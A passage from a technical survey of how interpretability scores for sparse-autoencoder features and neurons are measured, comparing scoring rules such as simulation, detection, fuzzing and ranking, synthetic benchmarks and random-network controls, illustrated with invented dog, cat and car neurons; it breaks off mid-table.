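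$$r = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(a, \hat{a})}{\sigma_a\, \sigma_{\hat{a}}}$$

Only about 1,000 neurons, or 0.33%, scored 0.8 or more.

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the judge has to assess every token. Paulo and colleagues proposed two lighter scoring rules that need only yes-or-no answers. In detection, the judge identifies which whole passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the judge decides whether they are the ones that activate the feature. With the same judge, either rule takes at most a fifth of the compute of the least demanding form of simulation.

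The same description can get very different scores under different rules. A feature described as "Verbs that link a subject to additional information" scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection, where guessing would score 0.5. The description identified the right words but gave too little information about the passages they appear in. A feature for web addresses containing query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because the simulating judge had to work out which parts of each address would activate the feature.

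The invented neurons show what raises correlation and detection scores. Suppose the judge never misidentifies an animal or a car and, as in Paulo and colleagues' experiments, half the images in the detection test activate the neuron.

| Neuron | Description | Correlation | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Golden retrievers" | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A | "Dogs" | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| B | "Dogs" | 0.94 | 0.99 |
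| C | "Cats" | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| C | "Cats and cars" | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| D | "Dogs" | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Unit A responds to only one dog breed, yet its correlation with the description "dogs" is lower than C's correlation with a description that misses half of what C responds to. Detection is too lenient instead. It barely penalises "dogs" as a description of A, because few of the images that leave A inactive show dogs. It also gives C a score of 0.94 for a description that lists two unrelated things. If C fired on every cat and every car, "cats and cars" would get a perfect score on both correlation and detection.

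Harder negative examples would help with descriptions that are too broad. If all the inactive images in A's test showed other dogs, "dogs" would score 0.5, no better than guessing. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that random inactive passages are too varied to show whether a feature fires on a word in general or only in a particular context, and suggest using passages that activate similar features instead. Harder negative examples would not help with C, because "cats and cars" accurately describes the kinds of image it responds to.

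### Rare units and yes-or-no questions

Zhang and Wang object to yes-or-no scoring with the example of a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. Suppose the description mentions only Socrates, and the judge is tested on 100 tokens drawn at random. There is a 99% chance that none of them activates the feature ($0.9999^{100} \approx 0.99$), in which case the judge correctly answers "no" every time and the incomplete description gets a perfect score. An unrelated description, such as "volcanoes", would probably score just as well. A feature that fires on nearly every token has the reverse problem, because the test will contain almost no inactive examples to show that a description is too broad.

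This is a good argument against drawing test inputs at random, but the main experiments by Paulo and colleagues instead used 100 activating and 100 inactive passages for each feature. If half the activating passages mention Socrates and half mention Los Angeles, the description "Socrates" is right on half the activating passages and all the inactive ones, so it scores 0.75. The balanced test can still miss a rare second meaning. If only 5% of the activating passages mention Los Angeles and the rest mention Socrates, the same description scores 0.975.

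Even a balanced yes-or-no test doesn't measure how strongly a unit fires. Simulation does, but Zhang and Wang point out that a scale based on a unit's highest activation is sensitive to outliers. If a unit once reached 100 but usually ranges from 6 to 14, all its usual activations round to 1 on a scale from 0 to 10.

### Ranking three examples

Zhang and Wang's alternative is Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation, or DAME. It asks the judge to rank examples by strength, and it reports separate results for the features that contribute most. A feature's dominance on an input $x$ is its share of the total activation:

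$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}$$

If three features are active with strengths 6, 3 and 1, their dominance is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Dominance matters because activation is unevenly distributed. In the median SAE that Zhang and Wang examined, the ten most frequently firing features supplied 7.8% of the activation on an average input, though each SAE had thousands of features. A misleading description of one of these ten would affect many explanations but would barely change an average score over randomly chosen features.

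The procedure for each SAE is as follows:

1. Average each feature's dominance over many inputs, sort the features into four equal groups from most to least dominant, and draw 20 from each group.
2. Show the describer the 20 sequences that activate a feature most, without the activation values, and ask for one sentence of at most 15 words.
3. Sort the remaining sequences into high, middle and low activation.
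4. Give the judge the description and one example from each level, and ask it to rank them. Repeat this 20 times.

The score is perfect-ranking accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge gets the whole order right. There are six possible orders, so guessing would score about 17%. The main experiments used Mistral-7B, a small open model, as both describer and judge.

DAME would also have missed the Socrates feature, because it tests only fairly common features, those that fire in at least 80 of the sampled sequences. In the settings that Zhang and Wang give as typical, the sample has 1,600 sequences of 16 tokens, or 25,600 tokens. A feature that fires on 0.01% of tokens would fire two or three times in such a sample, so DAME would leave it out.

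Ranking scores also depend on something other than the number of concepts. Suppose a neuron fires on the high and middle examples but not on the low one. D fires equally strongly on all dogs, so a judge told "dogs" can only guess which of two dogs ranks higher, and D scores 50%. The uneven version of C fires more strongly on cats than on cars, so suppose its high example is a cat and its middle one is a car. The describer sees only the images that C fires on most strongly, so it would write "cats". The judge would correctly put the cat first, then guess between the car and an unrelated picture, and C would also score 50%. With the description "mainly cats, but also cars", C would score 100%, twice D's score.

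Real features rarely fire at a single strength, so D is an extreme case. But DAME gives higher scores to features whose strength can be predicted from the description, and a feature could stand for one concept even if its strength can't be predicted this way.

### The result for dominant features

Zhang and Wang applied DAME to more than 600 SAEs and more than 28,000 features. On average, the judge ranked all three examples correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest. The judge did worse on the most dominant quarter in 65% of the SAEs. The gap varied by SAE type.

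| Type of SAE | Accuracy for the most dominant quarter | Difference from the rest, in points | Median number of active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 61.5% | −5.9 | 49 |
| TopK | 59.2% | −5.1 | 100 |
| Matryoshka | 61.6% | −4.0 | 50 |
| PAnneal | 67.1% | −3.2 | 292 |
| Standard | 60.5% | −1.1 | 354 |
| JumpReLU | 58.7% | +1.1 | 682 |
| Gated | 60.8% | +1.7 | 1,383 |

(BatchTopK limits the number of active features across a batch of inputs rather than on each input. Matryoshka SAEs are nested, and PAnneal changes the form of the sparsity penalty during training.) The gap was largest in SAEs with few active features and absent in those with many. Zhang and Wang suggest that when hundreds of features are active at once, none contributes enough to be meaningfully dominant.

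The average gap of 2.3 points is small, less than half a question out of the 20 asked about each feature. It is too small to detect reliably in a single SAE, because 400 questions about the dominant quarter leave a sampling error of at least 2.4 points. The statistical evidence for the gap is strong ($p < 10^{-7}$) because it comes from many SAEs. But the gap was reversed in the SAEs that Zhang and Wang trained on GPT-2 Small, where the dominant features scored 2.7 points higher. They also tested larger models, and the dominant quarter scored lower in 75% of SAEs for Gemma 2 9B but in only 42% to 50% of those for three sizes of Qwen3, no more than expected by chance.

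Zhang and Wang found that neither firing frequency nor short descriptions explained the gap. Dominant features fire more often than others, but the gap was still 2.0 to 2.5 points when they were compared with features that fire about equally often. On 28 SAEs, raising the word limit for descriptions from 15 to 30 and then 60 changed the gap only from 4.5 points to 4.1 and then 4.8, while accuracy for all features rose from 57% to 60%.

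Zhang and Wang interpret the gap as evidence that dominant features are less monosemantic. On two SAEs chosen for their large gaps of 11.8 and 9.5 points, a yes-or-no test of the same features found almost no gap, and they conclude that such tests overlook the problem. Another possible explanation is that dominant features are as easy to recognise as others but fire at strengths that are harder to predict. The experiment with word limits fits this explanation slightly better. If dominant features had several nameable meanings, extra words should have helped them more than they helped other features, though a describer who sees only the top 20 sequences may not know about the other meanings.

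Zhang and Wang acknowledge that a description can predict a feature's behaviour without showing how many concepts the feature stands for. They note that a feature with five unrelated meanings can do well on their score if the description lists all five. They intend the 15-word limit on descriptions to discourage such lists, but a short description can still name unrelated concepts, as "cats and cars" does in three words. The descriptions in the main experiments also averaged about 23 words, which is over the limit.

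### Features and neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet

Extracted features have consistently had higher description scores than neurons. Templeton and colleagues compared 100 random SAE features from Claude 3 Sonnet with 100 random neurons. A larger model, Claude 3 Opus, wrote a description of each unit and used it to predict the unit's activations on new text. On average, the predictions were significantly better for the features. Templeton and colleagues also examined 50 units of each kind by hand and found that the neurons typically fired in several unrelated contexts.

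They then used a rubric for specificity, meaning how reliably the concept is present when a unit is active. Claude 3 Opus compared the description with text that activated the unit and gave a score from 0 to 3:

- 0 if the description has nothing to do with the text;
- 1 if it is related only vaguely, or to a part of the text far from the active tokens;
- 2 if it is loosely related to the active tokens, or related to text near them;
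- 3 if it cleanly identifies the active text.

The random features also scored significantly higher than neurons in the preceding layer. Templeton and colleagues also rated about 1,000 activations for each of four features chosen for having a clear meaning. Strong activations fitted the descriptions well, while weak ones were less specific. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. The researchers consider this a minor problem because the strongest activations have the most influence on the model's behaviour.

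The rubric covers only text on which the unit fires, so it cannot show when the unit fails to fire on its concept. If described as "dogs", A, B and D would all get 3 on every image that activates them, even though A fails to fire on 90 of the 100 dogs. C would also get 3 on every image that activates it if described as "cats and cars". Templeton and colleagues say that they had more trouble measuring sensitivity, which is how reliably a feature fires when its concept is present, because it is difficult to generate an unbiased sample of text about a concept and a feature may stand for something narrower than its description. As a basic check, they confirmed that the Golden Gate Bridge feature fired strongly on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages.

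Paulo and colleagues give numbers for a similar comparison in two other models. They counted only the 32 most active neurons on each token, which made the neurons sparser and improved their scores.

| Units | Fuzzing (median) | Detection (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, SAE with 131,000 features | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B, neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SAE with 262,000 features | 0.81 | 0.83 |
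| Llama 3.1 8B, neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Random descriptions | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Descriptions of the Llama neurons scored little better than random descriptions. This could be because most neurons mix too many concepts to describe well, or because the describer is bad at describing neurons. If most neurons are legible, as Cammarata believes, then poor descriptions would explain much of the result.

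### A poor description or a mixed unit

A good unit can score badly because the describer wrote a poor description of it. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that responds to writing about food, especially leftovers. When the describer saw the feature's top-activating passages, its description mentioned food and leftovers and scored 0.89 on both detection and fuzzing. When it saw passages from the feature's whole range of activation, it wrote a vague sentence about prepositions and articles that scored 0.54 on detection and 0.57 on fuzzing, close to chance.

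Another of their features shows the opposite. The describer wrote from the top passages that the feature stood for buffers, things that separate or protect, and this description scored 0.74 on detection. It wrote a longer description from the whole range, covering buffers, zones and cushions, and also "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, which scored 0.93. The higher score came from adding meanings that have little in common except some letters. The feature could be monosemantic for the string "buff", or polysemantic with meanings that happen to follow spelling, and the score doesn't help to decide which. The describer was instructed not to list possible interpretations.

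Some features are easier to describe by their effect on the model's output than by the passages that activate them. One feature in Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words connected with reputation, but the passages that activate it have no simple theme, and its detection score was only 0.6.

When people described 100 features for Paulo and colleagues, their descriptions had median scores of 0.75 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, practically the same as those from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. The human descriptions scored higher on simulation, at 0.36 against about 0.30 for the models' descriptions. The models' writing was therefore not the main limit on the fuzzing and detection scores, although people and models may fail to notice the same things.

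Because it is hard to separate the quality of a description from the interpretability of the feature, Paulo and Belrose dropped descriptions altogether in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, keep the description but use several scores to find out what is wrong. Three of the scores concern activation:

- For clarity, a language model writes new texts from the description, and the score is high if they activate the unit more than ordinary texts do.
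- For responsiveness, the model rates real texts for whether they contain the concept, and the score is high if those that do activate the unit more than those that don't.
- Purity uses the same ratings but is high only if the strongest activations are reserved for the concept.

The fourth score, faithfulness, concerns the unit's effect on the model's output.

Examples from Puri and colleagues show how the pattern of scores can indicate whether the problem lies in the description or the feature. One feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its description was just "belt". Clarity was low because new texts about belts did not activate the feature, while responsiveness and purity were high, so the description was at fault. For another feature, the description captured the main concept but purity was low, and they concluded that this feature was clearly polysemantic.

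Low purity alone doesn't support that conclusion, as the invented images show. The table includes a neuron that fires on all 100 cats and all 100 cars. Clarity and responsiveness are each the share of the concept's examples that activate the neuron, minus the share of the comparison images that do. Purity is average precision, which combines precision at different activation thresholds.

| Neuron | Description | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
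|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cats and all cars | "Cats" | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| D | "Golden retrievers" | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| A | "Dogs" | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

A's low clarity and responsiveness show that "dogs" is too broad. But D's scores have the same pattern as those of the neuron for cats and cars, with even lower purity, because "golden retrievers" is too narrow. Trying a second description would distinguish the two neurons. "Dogs" gives D a purity of 1, whereas the other neuron can reach 1 only with a description that joins two unrelated things. Someone still has to decide whether those things are unrelated. The framework of Puri and colleagues doesn't require that decision, since it accepts a unit with several unrelated meanings as long as the description covers them all.

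They also found that a description can have a good simulation score but poor purity. They took 1,000 neurons from one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, with descriptions from an earlier project that had trained its describer to do well on simulation. Many of these descriptions had low purity. The 10% with the best simulation scores were only marginally better in clarity and responsiveness, and their purity was worse.

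### Several descriptions for one unit

If a unit may have several meanings, it seems sensible to give it several descriptions. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) collects 1,000 passages from the top 1% of a unit's activations, sorts them into five clusters by the similarity of their text, and has a language model describe each cluster. The score is the average similarity between the five descriptions, and the paper counts units with lower scores as more polysemantic.

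OpenAI's earlier project had labelled one neuron in GPT-2 XL as possibly monosemantic, but the neuron received descriptions about quantities and periods of time, personal experiences, and indefinite articles before nouns. A single description would have hidden this variety, though clustering might have produced some of it. Clusters based on the text of whole passages will differ in subject even if the neuron responds to something that all the passages share.

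The descriptions therefore need their own test. The paper generated new texts from each description and measured how well the neuron's activation separated these texts from ordinary text. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons | Best of five | Average of five |
|---|---|---|
| From the neuron's own clusters | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| From random sentences | 0.68 | 0.54 |
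| Taken from other neurons | 0.65 | 0.52 |

The neuron's own descriptions were clearly better than random ones. However, the best of five random descriptions reached 0.65 to 0.68 only because there were five chances, so the figure of 0.85 is less impressive than it looks. The average of 0.65 suggests that many of the descriptions predict activation only weakly, so a neuron with five different descriptions may not have five meanings.

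The score also depends on how broad the unit is. Suppose two descriptions have a similarity of 0.8 if both are about dogs, cats or cars, 0.4 if they are about different species, and 0.2 if one is about cats and the other about cars. D, with five clusters of dogs, scores 0.80, and C, with three clusters of cats and two of cars, scores 0.44. A neuron for "animal" with five clusters, each about a different species, would score 0.40 and so appear more polysemantic than C. The uneven version of C would appear monosemantic, since the top 1% of its activations are all on cats.

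### How far to trust the judge

A low score can also result from the judge's error. Paulo and colleagues compared their scores with human ratings, from 1 to 4, of how well descriptions of 81 features fitted passages that activated them. The rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Two scores that take less compute, one of them based on the similarity between embeddings of the description and the passages, had correlations of only 0.32 and 0.34. These figures show that the judges recognise a good description fairly well, but because people rated only the descriptions, they don't show whether a unit with a good description has one meaning.

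Weaker judge models give lower scores. With the same descriptions, the median fuzzing score was 0.70 when Llama 3.1 8B was the judge and 0.76 with either Llama 3.1 70B or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Puri and colleagues measured how often several models agreed with GPT-4o on whether a text expressed a concept clearly, partly or not at all. GPT-4o mini agreed on 93% of the texts that GPT-4o rated "not at all" and 79% of those it rated "clearly", but only 45% of those it rated "partly", which their method discards as ambiguous. Llama 3.2 1B was unusable because only 9% of its answers were valid.

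The choice of judge can also change the size of a finding. Zhang and Wang repeated their dominance experiment on six SAEs with a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as describer, judge or both. Dominant features scored worse on average in every combination, but the gap varied widely.

| Describer | Judge | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B | 11.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Mistral-7B | 3.3 |
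| Mistral-7B | GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8 |

The gap was several times larger when one model did both jobs. Six SAEs are too few to show why, but a model may get information from its own descriptions that other models don't, and this may help more with some features than with others.

This sensitivity makes small differences between dictionaries hard to interpret. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) includes a version of detection, with GPT-4o mini as judge, among its eight standard tests for SAEs. Several recent SAE designs were often hard to tell apart on the benchmark, though detection scores did rise with dictionary size and sparsity. Larger and sparser dictionaries may have cleaner features, but their features also tend to be narrower, and narrow features are easier to describe.

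## Testing the measures on known features and random networks

Since nobody has a complete list of a language model's concepts, researchers test the scores in artificial cases where they know the answer. In a positive control, they generate data from features they chose, and units that match those features should score high. In a negative control, they replace a trained network, or part of an SAE, with random numbers, and a score meant to detect learned concepts should drop.

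### The ratio score

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, trained small networks on 512 made-up features. In most experiments, each feature had a one in 64 chance of appearing in an input, so inputs contained eight on average. A fixed random projection compressed the 512 feature strengths into 64 numbers, and the network was trained to recover the strengths through a layer of neurons.

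To score the neurons, the researchers switched on one feature at a time at strength 1. If $a_{ij}$ is the activation of neuron $i$ when only feature $j$ is present, the neuron's ratio score is

$$r_i = \frac{\max_j a_{ij}}{\sum_j \max(0, a_{ij}) + 10^{-10}}$$

The tiny constant prevents division by zero if the neuron never fires. A neuron that responds 9 to one feature and 1 to another scores $9/(9+1) = 0.9$. Jermyn and colleagues generally call a neuron monosemantic only if it scores above 0.999, so this one doesn't qualify. It would qualify only if its responses to the other 511 features totaled less than about 0.009.

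They acknowledge that the threshold is arbitrary. In one network with 1,024 neurons, 503 of the features had a single neuron above the threshold and five had two. The other four had neurons that scored between 0.9 and 0.999, so with a threshold of 0.9, every feature would have had at least one neuron above it.

Networks trained at different learning rates made equally small errors on this task but had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. A network's performance therefore doesn't show how monosemantic its neurons are.

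The ratio score needs a complete list of features, and its value depends on how finely the list divides them. Suppose the 100 dogs in the invented collection belong to ten equally common breeds. C responds equally to cats and cars, so it scores 0.5. D scores 1 if the list contains "dog", but only 0.1 if the list contains the ten breeds instead, which is lower than C's score. This problem doesn't arise in a toy network, because the researchers wrote the list themselves. The score also tests only one feature at a time, so a neuron that fires only when two features occur together would score 0, even though it might have a clear meaning.

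### Descriptions with the order reversed

Positive controls can also test description scores. Zhang and Wang used them to check whether DAME, in which a judge ranks examples by activation strength, detects mistakes that other scoring rules miss. They made 80 synthetic features, each of which fires strongly on one kind of scene, moderately on another and not at all on a third. For each feature they wrote a correct description and a closely matched wrong one that swapped the strong and moderate scenes. They then scored both descriptions with every rule on the same 18 sets of three examples.

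| Scoring rule | Features on which the correct description scored higher | Success rate, counting ties as half |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking (DAME) | 80 of 80 | 100% |
| Activation strength in bins | 67 of 80 | 88% |
| Three yes-or-no rules | At most 22 of 80 | 58%, 31% and 24% |

The yes-or-no rules had little chance of succeeding on this test, because both descriptions give the same answer about whether a scene activates the feature. Ties would have produced a success rate of 50%. Two of the rules did worse, which means the wrong description scored higher more often than the correct one.

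The result confirms that ranking takes account of differences in strength, which yes-or-no questions ignore. But the two descriptions differed only in the order of strengths, not in the number of meanings, so the test doesn't show that DAME can detect a polysemantic feature. A test of that would have to compare descriptions such as "cats" and "cats and cars" for neuron C, and even then a success would show only that the judge recognises the fuller description.

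### Scoring without a judge

Zhang and Wang also used synthetic data to check their finding that the most dominant features, those that contribute most to the total activation, are less monosemantic. They trained 210 SAEs on data with known concepts and scored them without a language model. For a feature and a concept, let $r$ be the share of the feature's firings on which the concept is present, and let $p$ be the share of all examples on which it is present. The containment score is

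$$\frac{r - p}{1 - p}$$

The score is 1 if the feature never fires without the concept, and 0 on average if the two are unrelated. A, B and D score 1 for "dog". C scores $(0.5 - 0.1)/(1 - 0.1) \approx 0.44$ for "cat". For each feature, the researchers chose the best concept on half of the examples and computed the score on the other half, so that chance matches would not inflate it.

The dominant quarter of features averaged between 0.08 and 0.09, depending on the size of the SAE, and the rest averaged between 0.10 and 0.11. The difference was very consistent across SAEs ($p \approx 10^{-12}$), so the dominance finding doesn't depend entirely on a judge's errors. But both groups scored very low. The average feature got only about a tenth of the way from chance to perfect containment, far less than C does. SAEs that recover so little of the truth may be a poor guide to SAEs whose features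 mostly look coherent.

Zhang and Wang also analysed 105 of these SAEs to test whether dominant features, like C, respond to either of two concepts. Dominant features had an average correlation of 0.45 with the best single concept and 0.62 with the best either-or pair, compared with 0.27 and 0.36 for other features. Zhang and Wang emphasise that the gap between the groups is largest for either-or pairs. But allowing a second concept raised the average correlation by about a third in both groups, so the larger gap is weak evidence that dominant features are especially likely to combine concepts.

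Dominant features also had the higher correlation with a single concept, even though their containment was lower. This is possible because missing examples of a concept lowers a feature's correlation but not its containment. A fires only on dogs, so its containment is perfect, but its correlation with "dog" is only 0.30 because it misses most dogs.

### Which SAEs recover the true features

Larger synthetic benchmarks are designed to imitate the structure of real concepts. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates vectors of 768 numbers from 16,384 known features. About two thirds of the features belong to trees, in which a child can be active only if its parent is, as with "golden retriever" and "dog". Two children of the same parent are never active together. Features in different trees can be correlated, and some are much more common than others.

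The SAEs in the benchmark have 4,096 features, fewer than the data, because researchers expect a real language model to have more features than any SAE trained on it. The benchmark pairs each SAE feature with the true feature whose direction is closest. It then measures how well their firings agree, using the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

As dog detectors, D scores 1, B about 0.95 and A about 0.18.

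Matryoshka (nested) SAEs recovered the true features best, with an average F1 of up to about 0.88, although their reconstructions were poor. Simple classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the vectors contained information that the SAEs did not extract.

Matching Pursuit SAEs, by contrast, reconstructed the vectors best but recovered the features poorly. These SAEs choose features one at a time, each time taking the one that best fits the part of the vector still unexplained. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same number of features into fewer dimensions, so that the features' directions overlapped more, these SAEs explained more of the variance, but the features they learned matched the true ones less well.

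Another synthetic test had a different winner. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions and gave each SAE the same number of features. They counted how many true features closely matched one of the SAE's directions.

| Frequencies of the true features | TopK | BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
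| All equal | 99.9% recovered | Almost none recovered |
| Widely varied | 43% recovered | 7% to 9% recovered |

When feature frequencies varied, every type of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. An SAE can explain this much with so few correct features because, at the frequencies used in the experiment, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all firings.

Matryoshka SAEs score highest in one benchmark and near the bottom in the other. The first comparison did not include TopK, and the two recovery scores measure different things. The F1 score is an average over the SAE's own features, so an SAE can score well while missing most of the true ones. An SAE with 4,096 features could match at most a quarter of the 16,384 in SynthSAEBench. The data also differ. A nested SAE is designed to learn broad features before narrow ones, which should help when the features form trees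 but has no obvious benefit when they are independent. Identifying the best SAE for a real network from these results would require knowing which kind of data the network's activations resemble. Both benchmarks show that good reconstruction is not evidence that an SAE has learned the correct features.

### SAEs on random networks

Negative controls test whether a measure gives high scores even when there are no learned features to find. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared trained Pythia language models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with versions that had random weights. Some of the random versions kept the trained word embeddings, while others were random throughout. The researchers trained separate SAEs on several layers of each model, sampled 100 features from each SAE,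 and ran the usual description tests.

For the largest model, the fuzzing results for trained and random networks overlapped. Scores fell close to chance only in a harsher control that gave each occurrence of a word a new random vector, so that even the network's input had no consistent representation.

The random networks' features had a simple pattern. One feature's top examples all contained the word "small", and another's all contained "tasks". The describer wrote that the first feature stood for adjectives of size or things described by their size, which is much too broad. Such a description can still score well, just as "dogs" does for neuron A.

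A random network can have word features because random weights preserve much of the structure of the input. Suppose an input vector is $x = Dz$, where $D$ holds the concepts' directions and $z$ lists their strengths, most of which are zero. Multiplying by random weights $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$. This changes the directions but not the sparse list $z$, so an SAE may still recover it. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random layers with a nonlinear function can make activations even sparser, but they did not settle which effect matters more.

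The "small" feature probably does respond to one thing, as its description score indicates, but the score doesn't show that the network learned the concept or uses it. Because random networks can also produce high scores, a high score on a trained network could come from patterns already present in the text.

To separate the two cases, Heap and colleagues measured how widely a feature's activation spreads over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of its activation that falls on token $t$, the entropy is

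$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A feature that fires only on "small" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight different words has an entropy of 3. In trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if features become more abstract. In random networks, it was usually lower and did not rise in the same way. High entropy alone does not indicate quality, because the harsher control also had high entropy. But some features in the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model had both high entropy and high description scores, which suggests that they stand for abstract concepts with clear meanings.

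Other evidence suggests that description scores can separate trained networks from random ones. Bricken and colleagues found a clear difference in a one-layer model. Heap and colleagues found relatively low scores for random versions of their smaller models, but the gap narrowed as models grew. An earlier study of chess-playing models found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is different because its concepts tend to be rare, which suits an SAE, while a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare. They claim only that average description scores don't show SAEs finding more in trained networks than in random ones, not that SAEs find nothing more.

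### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues left the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In one baseline, the decoder directions were random and stayed fixed while everything else trained. In another, the directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In a third, the encoder weights, which largely determine when a feature fires, were random and fixed. The table shows the results for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, using the starting distribution the researchers chose for each baseline.

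| SAE | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random fixed directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random fixed encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Probing accuracy measures how well the best single feature predicts a labelled concept, where guessing would score 0.50. Causal editing tests whether changing features can alter one fact in the model's output without disturbing others. The sparse autoencoder whose directions stayed near their random initial values had an average description score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one.

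Across three layers, two models and several baselines, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than the baselines in all 30 comparisons. They were also significantly better at probing in 21 comparisons and at causal editing in 20. The paper's conclusion that the baselines match trained SAEs is therefore somewhat too strong. The description scores came from a single run with 200 features per SAE.

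The baseline with the most impressive scores is also less random than it sounds, because training can turn each direction a long way toward something meaningful. A direction can have a cosine of 0.8 with its random starting direction and still have a cosine of 0.6 with a true feature at right angles to that start, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which still allows a cosine of about 0.31 with a true feature. Probing accuracy fell only from 0.66 to 0.64, and the causal editing score from 0.73 to 0.68.

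In the first two baselines, the encoder could still learn when each feature should fire, even though the features' directions were random. Description scores depend only on when features fire, so the random encoder is the fairest control for them. With it, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7, while the average score for a trained SAE was 0.90. Description scores do fall when the part of the SAE they measure is random, although 30% is still a lot for features that nobody trained to respond to anything in particular.

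Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than a judgment on SAEs themselves. If a new design clearly beat all three baselines, that would be better evidence that it had learned real features.

### What a measure should pass

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, proposes five requirements for a score that compares SAEs:

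- It should rise with the SAE's true quality wherever that is known.
- It should increase as the SAE trains.
- It should give nearly the same result when repeated with a different random seed.
- Differences between SAEs should be much larger than the score's own fluctuations.
- The ranking should not depend on settings that are supposed to be interchangeable.

Chanin checked six of the tests in SAEBench against these requirements. Two tests that measure the effect of removing features failed several of them. With some settings, these two tests gave SAEs lower scores the longer the SAEs were trained, and scores from one of the two were negatively correlated with true quality on synthetic data.

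Description scores varied little when the test was repeated on one SAE, with a mean of 0.839 and a standard deviation of 0.004. A difference of less than about 0.016 between two single runs therefore means little. But when Chanin trained four slightly different Matryoshka SAEs three times each, only seven of 34 measurements reliably separated the four designs, and the description score was not one of them. The synthetic data could not be used to check the description score's accuracy, because synthetic features have no meaning for a language model to describe.

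The requirement that scores rise during training is debatable for a measure of monosemanticity. Training rewards reconstruction and sparsity, so it could improve an SAE's reconstructions while making some of its features less clear. The other requirements are not enough, because a score could be repeatable and precise while measuring the wrong thing. A measure of learned concepts should give clearly lower values for random networks and for SAEs with random encoders. A measure of monosemanticity should also fall when researchers combine two features with unrelated meanings into one unit, which would create a real version of neuron C. Tests of hierarchy need controls as well. The usual rule treats two features as parent and child if the parent is active whenever the child is. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) shows that this rule also accepts unrelated pairs, such as a feature for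 times and days and a supposed child for political parties.

### How far synthetic results carry over

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso see their benchmark as a minimum standard. Every feature in their data is an exact direction, the situation SAEs were designed for, so an SAE that fails there is unlikely to work on a language model. Success is much weaker evidence that an SAE will work on one, because some concepts in real networks may not be single directions, and nobody knows how many features a language model has, how strongly they are correlated or how they are arranged in hierarchies.

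Several of the benchmark's results match what researchers see in language models, which counts in its favour. Matryoshka SAEs do well on SAEBench despite poor reconstruction, Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but do poorly on SAEBench, and classifiers trained with labels beat both. But part of this evidence comes from SAEBench scores, some of which Chanin later found unreliable.

Korznikov and colleagues found that TopK SAEs recovered far more true features than other designs on their synthetic data. On Gemma 2 2B, however, TopK SAEs with random parts scored almost as well as fully trained ones, as was the case for the other designs. The researchers conclude that TopK's advantage on synthetic data was an artefact of the simplified data. This doesn't follow from their evidence, because if the usual scores don't measure whether an SAE has found the true features, a trained TopK SAE could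 have found them and still scored about the same as one with random parts.

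## Coarse and fine concepts: tests of hierarchy

Suppose again that there are ten breeds of ten dogs each. Neuron B has an overlap of 0.9 with "dog", which would put it near the top of almost any ranking of dog detectors, but it never fires on a golden retriever. An average over all dogs can't show this, because it treats the ten golden retrievers it misses like any other ten errors. Suppose also that a fifth neuron, E, misses one dog of every breed.

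| Neuron | Overlap with "dog" | Recall on golden retrievers | Recall on each other breed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
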